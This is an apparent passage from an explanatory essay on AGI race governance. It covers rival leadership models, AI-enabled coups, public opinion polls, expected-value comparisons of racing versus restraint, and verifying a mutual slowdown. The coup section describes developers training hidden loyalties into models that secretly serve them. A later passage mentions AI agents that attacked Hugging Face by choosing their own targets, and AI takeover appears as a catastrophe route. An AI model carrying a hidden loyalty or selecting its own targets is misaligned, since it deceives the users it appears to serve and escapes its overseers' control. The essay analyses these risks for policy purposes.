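| A joint international project leads | A council of governments that includes rivals | Voting rules and each member's inspectors |
| Several actors stay level | Several governments and companies | One another |

### A company in the lead

The best argument for a company winning is that it has no army or police and has to obey the courts. It also makes money by selling its AI to as many customers as it can, which spreads the benefits.

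This argument depends on the company staying weaker than the state. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were large enough. If a company ran that project, the people in charge would be unelected.

Checks on leaders inside AI companies are uneven. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because the company couldn't operate without them, and it wouldn't work if AI did their jobs. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders can't replace him.

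### AI-enabled coups

In August 1991, Soviet officials including the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power. Soldiers refused to storm the parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to a coup in three ways.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
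- Developers could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then serve them while appearing to serve its users.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Wiblin's interview with Tom Davidson (2025) describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third route might be the hardest to recognise, because each step could look legal.

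Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their models for hidden loyalties and to share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers. Using several suppliers makes a complete takeover much harder but partial sabotage more likely. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of selling an army a model with a hidden loyalty. If one supplier provides everything, the whole system has a 5% chance of being compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third, that chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one third is compromised rises to 14%.

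Hardly anyone defends rule by a small group. The best case for it is that a few well-informed people could stop every dangerous AI project at once, without waiting for a treaty. But the group would be made up of people willing to seize power, and nobody could remove them if they turned out to be cruel or wrong. A coup could also follow a victory by any company or country, including a democracy.

### One national project

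A government could replace its competing AI companies with a single project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) find that this might reduce racing among Western developers and give spies fewer places to attack. The reduction in racing fits Gan's model, in which labs race less hard when there are fewer of them.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A single project might widen the American lead and ease the pressure to race, or it might prompt China to speed up. Bureaucracy could also slow the project, which would be good or bad depending on how dangerous it is to develop AI quickly.

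In Forethought's summary of the essay, Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse overall, but they tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. If three companies had similar models, investigators could use two of them to look for a hidden loyalty in the third. With only one project, nobody outside it would have an AI good enough to check its models. Congress and the courts could still supervise an American project, but only as far as they knew what it was doing. The Chinese Communist Party would control both a Chinese project and the people overseeing it.

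### A coalition of democracies

The entente strategy would give the lead to a coalition, which could be a real partnership or an American project with foreign supporters, or something in between, depending largely on its voting rules. On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar discusses a US-led coalition, modelled on Intelsat, that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon.

Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and gave members votes according to their investment. The American member started with 61% of the votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote, but a later agreement capped each member's share at 40%. More than 100 countries eventually joined, and the United States got a worldwide network in return for giving up some control.

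Members of an AI coalition would have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could refuse to supply a partner that broke the rules. The strongest objection is that countries left out of the coalition could start a rival superintelligence project, which would bring back the race. The Soviet Union stayed out of the satellite consortium Intelsat and set up a rival network, but that did little harm. Cooperation on AI so far is mostly defensive. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

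### A joint international project

The best argument for an international laboratory is that it would remove the reason to race more directly than any other outcome. If the United States and China owned the same project, neither could lose to the other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours the idea, though its author calls it a work in progress.

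People often compare a joint international AGI project to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. But CERN publishes its results, which have little military value. Members of an AGI project would have to stop one another from stealing the model and continuing alone. The United States and China would also need to trust each other a great deal to start the project, and with that much trust they might be able to agree not to build AGI yet.

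A successful international project would also have a monopoly, so if its council made a terrible decision, no outside rival could resist. Vetoes would guard against recklessness if any member could stop a training run and restarting it required a large majority, but letting any member veto a shutdown would make recklessness harder to stop.

### Several actors at rough parity

If several governments or companies keep their AI about equally capable, nobody has to trust a single winner. If one of them abuses its AI, the others are strong enough to resist, and a laboratory that finds a better safety method can share it with the rest. Most capability tests put American and Chinese models a few months apart, which is already close to this balance.

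Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are evenly matched, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins. Each extra project also adds another chance of losing control. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope, because firms that start out even may be able to coordinate their pace.

Parity between states doesn't protect people from their own governments. The nuclear balance of the Cold War stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from conquering each other, but the Soviet government still sent dissidents to labour camps.

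### Countries in between, and the Manchester Compact

Most countries can't compete for the lead, but some are trying to control how AI affects them. Burrows notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that Kenya and Rwanda have passed laws to keep data under local control, and that India and Brazil have AI strategies built around needs such as farming and healthcare. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are working on regional standards and shared data. These measures give governments more say over AI within their own countries, but not over models that companies are training in the United States or China.

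On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
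- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails limits speed. The government words the first as "AI does what we want", which doesn't specify who "we" are, so a model that obeyed a dictator perfectly would pass. The third guardrail could do more to prevent a coup if the experts checked for hidden loyalties and checked who had access to the best systems.

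*British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as a possible bridge between countries. But his September speech to the United Nations also brought an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*), so Beijing may not regard Britain as neutral.

The US government could be the larger obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reports that American officials planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20 works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Burnham may be able to avoid part of this dispute, because he has offered other countries the help of Britain's existing AI Security Institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting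 international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law. Britain is therefore asking other countries to accept principles that it hasn't yet written into law.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. IT-Online reports that Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and ran two separate surveys in the United States.

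| | Median share who trust it | Median share who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Each median is the figure for the middle country in a ranking, so Greece counts as much as India. The medians also hide large differences between countries. In Japan, only 7% trusted China. In Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, people were more likely to trust China than the United States, according to The National (2025), but at least half in each country also trusted the United States. Many people there evidently don't think they are choosing a side.

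The answers partly reflect people's general opinion of each country. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Pew's question was also about regulation, not about who should have the most powerful AI. A Canadian might prefer European rules for chatbots but want the United States to have the best military AI.

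Pew did not survey China, and there seems to be no public poll that asks Chinese adults whom they trust to regulate AI or whether they would slow it down for safety. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and someone who likes AI products may still oppose a race to superintelligence.

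### Asking Americans to choose

American pollsters have asked more directly about speed and safety. Gallup ran one poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports one by the polling company Change Research. In an earlier survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked its question twice, before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership.

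| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
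| Change Research, 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter rules or not, if they might give China the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, earlier poll | Develop AI as quickly as possible, or put limits on it | Speed rose from 19% to 33% after the question about China; 50% still wanted limits |

The preference for caution holds across several wordings, including some that name China. But the last poll shows that mentioning the threat can change many people's answers, and none of these questions described the stakes as supporters of racing see them. Losing the lead could mean slightly worse chatbots or a Chinese government able to dominate the world. Support for speed would probably be higher if a question described the second outcome, and lower if it included a 10% chance of human extinction from racing.

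Americans sound more competitive when they aren't asked to choose between safety and leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 34% said it was somewhat important. Support was strongest among Republicans (54%, compared with 34% of Democrats) and people aged 65 or over (56%, compared with 26% of those under 30). Swartz reports that most voters in a 2025 poll wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Most Americans seem to want both safety and the lead, but a majority choose safety if they can have only one.

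Many respondents also misjudge which country is ahead. In Pew's 2026 survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although American models lead on most tests. A question about whether to risk losing the American lead may make little sense to people who think China is already ahead.

Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other countries developing them first. A player in a trust dilemma would answer the same way. A yes-or-no question about building such weapons would not reveal this condition.

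### The 64 percent

The most quoted finding about superintelligence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. It reported that 64% wanted developers either never to build "superhuman AI" or to wait until they can prove it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, published the results.

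| Opinion on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| In between | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

Nearly half of the 64% rejected superhuman AI altogether. The Future of Life Institute quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the last group, including people who would let companies build superhuman AI in the normal way and people who weren't sure.

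Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI. This helped people who had never thought about the subject, but the answers therefore show what people think after a short briefing. 59% of respondents called competing with other countries a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

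Respondents could also support conflicting policies. Of those surveyed, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. The survey is good evidence that Americans want more caution, but poor evidence of which policy they want.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, write that a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%. That poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, but someone could believe this and still want to build superintelligence before China does.

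### Public preference and legitimacy

A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Public opinion matters here because an AI catastrophe could kill people who never agreed to the risk. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows more. Similarly, the experts who estimated the danger of competition in the Delphi study have no special right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

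But public consent to a policy doesn't make it work. About seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began in 2003, and many later thought it was a mistake. A poll can't establish whether safety rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI, or what China would do if it took the lead. And Americans can consent only for themselves, while a race between their companies would also put people in other countries, such as Kenya and China, at risk.

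## Whether preferring one winner justifies racing

Someone can want the United States to beat China in AI and still think the country shouldn't race. Racing might raise America's chance of winning, but it would also raise the chance of a catastrophe that leaves no winner. As *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out, a country can come out of an arms race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than it would have been under another strategy.

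### Comparing racing with restraint

Let a safe victory by the preferred side be worth 1, a safe victory by the rival *v*, and a catastrophe 0. The expected value of a strategy is then the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the expected value of a safe victory.

Suppose that racing brings a 25% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 90% chance that the preferred side wins. Without racing, the risk is 10% and the chance of winning is 60%.

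Racing: 0.75 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*) = 0.675 + 0.075*v*

Not racing: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*) = 0.54 + 0.36*v*

Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.47. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be 20% as good as an American one should favour racing, which is worth 0.69 to them, compared with 0.61 for restraint. Someone who thinks it would be 80% as good also prefers an American victory, but should oppose racing, because it is worth 0.74 to them and restraint is worth 0.83.

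The next table shows how this threshold moves when one input changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Input | Threshold if it is ten points lower | Threshold if it is ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe when racing (25%) | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Risk of catastrophe when not racing (10%) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Chance of winning when racing (90%) | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Chance of winning when not racing (60%) | 0.60 | 0.23 |

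In this example, the two risks matter more than the two chances of winning. Anyone who thinks a rival's victory is no worse than a catastrophe should not race, however much they dislike the rival, if the risk of catastrophe from racing rose above 40% or the preferred side's chance of winning without racing rose above 75%.

The figures for not racing also depend on what the rival does. Suppose restraint gives a 30% chance of winning and a 22% risk if the rival races anyway, but a 70% chance and a 6% risk if the rival holds back too. With the figures for racing unchanged, the threshold is about 0.94 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government could therefore disagree about racing because one expects it to race anyway and the other expects it to hold back.

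### Why the risk of racing might be high

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AGI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. AI systems could take over, or a small group could misuse AI that obeyed it. A frightened rival could start a war. A series of disruptions could together cause a collapse, and people could gradually hand over so much power to AI that they couldn't take it back. Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5% chance, the total risk would be about 23%, and solving alignment would lower it only to about 19%.

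They also argue that laws, treaties and public debate take time, and that better AI can't speed them up much. Safety research needs time too. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. This partly answers the claim that racing helps researchers by giving them the more capable models they need to learn from sooner. And a test that finds a model dangerous does little good if pressure from competitors keeps the developer from stopping.

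After adding the benefits of cooperation, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give mutual restraint a payoff of 5, racing alone 3 and mutual racing 1, which makes the contest a trust dilemma. They chose these numbers to reflect their conclusions, so they aren't separate evidence for those conclusions. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival were certain to race regardless. They think no country is in that position, because restraint makes a rival less likely to race. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much American restraint would slow China.

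Rendall and colleagues warn that if a country races, a rival could overtake it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so in a crisis both sides might believe they were stronger. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would deliberately attack to stop a rival's project, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who dismiss it may also ignore the danger of losing control. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

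Rendall and colleagues want the United States to research alignment and share what it learns, even without a treaty, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They note that during the Cold War, Washington shared information with Moscow about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make every strategy safer, but it could also make racing more tempting. If it halved both risks in the example, the threshold would rise from 0.47 to 0.74, because halving removes more risk from racing.

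Tegmark's argument against the entente strategy amounts to putting the risk of racing close to 100%, which would make racing worth almost nothing whoever wins. In *The Hopium Wars*, he challenges anyone who has a plan for controlling AGI to publish it. He argues that companies have no good reason to keep such a plan secret, because even the loser of the race would want the winner to keep control.

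He proposes that countries develop as fast as they like "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes. They would hold back AGI until its developers could show with numbers that it was safe, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

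The comparison with jet engines leaves out the rivalry. A country gains little by letting its airlines fly with dangerous engines, but it might gain a great deal by reaching AGI first if control turned out to be possible. Self-interest would therefore be enough only if both governments came close to sharing Tegmark's view of the risk. Officials would also need a way to tell which systems people can control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face presumably counted as tools until they chose their own targets.

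### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept most of these dangers and reply that American restraint wouldn't remove them. If China races anyway, most of the risk remains, and the United States has given up its lead. In this case the threshold was 0.94, so even someone who thought a Chinese victory would be 90% as good as an American one should race. *China won't win the AI race* concedes that carefully chosen estimates can justify racing if the two countries can't coordinate. But it adds that anyone who accepts that argument should regret having to race and should look for a way out.

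A large lead might also give its holder time to make AI safer, as Aschenbrenner argued. He wanted the United States to use that lead to negotiate international safety rules. If such a lead cut the risk of racing from 25% to 15%, the threshold in the first example would rise to 0.82.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan would require China to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence. Washington would then have to persuade or force Beijing to accept its rules, and would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. The last condition seems especially doubtful, because a government that had raced for years out of fear of China might not want to stop once it was ahead. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, since China would catch up if the country just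 waited.

A 2024 analysis quantified the case for racing using the Monte Carlo method, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and averages the results. It valued extinction at 0 and a future led by an international AI project at 1, and used the average inputs below.

| Who builds transformative AI | Value if humanity survives | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 0.95 | 10% |
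| China, after a race | 0.80 | 20% |
| China, with the United States out of the race | 0.85 | 15% |
| An international project | 1.00 | 2% |

Racing came out slightly ahead, at 0.754 compared with 0.722 for leaving the field to China. This surprised the author, who had set out to argue for a pause.

One simplification lowered the estimated value of racing. The simulation gave the United States a one-year lead but drew each country's completion date separately from a very wide range, so the United States won only about 53% of the races. If it had won 90%, racing would have been worth about 0.83.

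The estimate of extinction risk favored racing much more. The analysis assumed that a hurried United States would be less likely to cause extinction than an unhurried China. It put the risk after an American victory at 10%, a deliberately moderate figure. If that risk had been above about 16%, racing would have been the worse choice. The author's own estimate was about 55%.

The analysis also compared racing with an extreme form of restraint, in which the United States drops out and China builds the technology alone. If the United States instead tried to set up an international project, the attempt was better than racing at a 20% chance of success but not at 10%. The averages imply a break-even point of about 13%.

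### How much speed safety costs

A country can also take more precautions without leaving the race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) estimated the cost of the safety laws that American legislators were then considering. These would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass deaths. Alexander put the cost of testing at about $25 million for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits.

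On these figures, the safety rules would reduce an American advantage in computing power over China from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Alexander equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by about three to six days.

He thought chip exports mattered far more. He cited a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of a leading chip to China. He argued that safety rules might even help the United States, because data centres secure enough to contain a dangerous AI also keep out Chinese spies.

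Rohit Krishnan's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of these points but disputes the 1 to 2%. He writes that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but strains the business by far more than that. He argues that rules slow down everyone who has to wait for approval, and that they tend to grow. Krishnan sorts possible futures by five factors, including how quickly AI improves itself and how long China needs to catch up. Four settings for each factor give 1,024 combinations, and he thinks Alexander's conclusion holds in only some of them.

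Krishnan is right that delay is a better measure than money, but he doesn't measure it either. As a rough example, Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. If it finished four models a year and each wait stopped all work on the next one, it would lose eight weeks a year. The real loss should be much smaller, because staff can keep working with older models. Still, a one-week delay per model would add up to four weeks a year. That is far more than Alexander's figures suggest, and the measured American lead is only a few months.

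### Slowing down alone

The leading country might be able to slow down on its own if its rival makes progress by copying it. *America First* suggests that Chinese companies may learn so much from public American models that slowing work on those models would slow China too, even without a treaty. The paper describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much foreign models depend on American ones.

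Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed. If China's progress is independent, China catches up in a year. If half of China's progress comes from copying the United States, China's speed falls to 75% of what it was, and catching up takes two years. The United States would get an extra year for safety work, but it would still lose its lead unless it sped up again.

American companies could also slow their public releases while still improving their models in private. This would protect their lead by giving China less to copy. But it would do little about AI systems that help build their own successors inside companies, which was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down.

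Restraint could also make a war less likely. Patell and Guest argue that a government's promise not to use superintelligence to destroy its rivals may help even if the rivals don't fully believe it. Chinese leaders might doubt that the United States could gain a decisive advantage, or think any advantage would be temporary. In that case, even partial reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking first.

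Threats are another alternative to racing. Under a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", each power would warn that it would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time, but they are unsure whether governments should try it. If companies became good at stopping cyberattacks, only the threat of a missile strike would be credible, and a mistaken report about a data centre could start a war.

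### Slowing down with China

On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

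Amodei thinks another outcome is more realistic. Democracies would slow their own companies and hold China back with security measures and export controls, while the Chinese government would limit AI because it threatened the Communist Party. This would not require a treaty, but neither side could be sure the other would keep developing AI slowly.

The export controls make this plan safer for the United States and less attractive to China. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese government reacted with hostility. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with tighter controls could look like a way to make the American lead permanent.

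If both countries did agree to go slower, inspectors would have to establish several things.

- They would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips were, including chips that companies rented abroad.
- They would need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre that serves customers might be allowed, while one that trains a more powerful model might not.
- They would have to test unreleased models and find out how much AI research those models were doing, since a company could obey every limit on chips and still advance with better algorithms.
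- They would have to catch cheating early. If everyone else works at half speed, a cheat working at full speed gains one month of progress for every two months that it goes unnoticed. To keep its gain below three months, inspectors would have to discover it within six.

Discovering a violation would help only if consequences followed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say penalties would have to be very strong, and perhaps apply to quite small violations, but that few concrete proposals exist beyond severe economic sanctions. The choice of inspectors would matter too. Beijing might not believe American evaluators, such as those Amodei wants inside AI companies. It would be more likely to believe Chinese inspectors, but they could learn enough to help Chinese companies catch up.

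Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not track. Verification might therefore work for only a limited time, though that could still be long enough to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.
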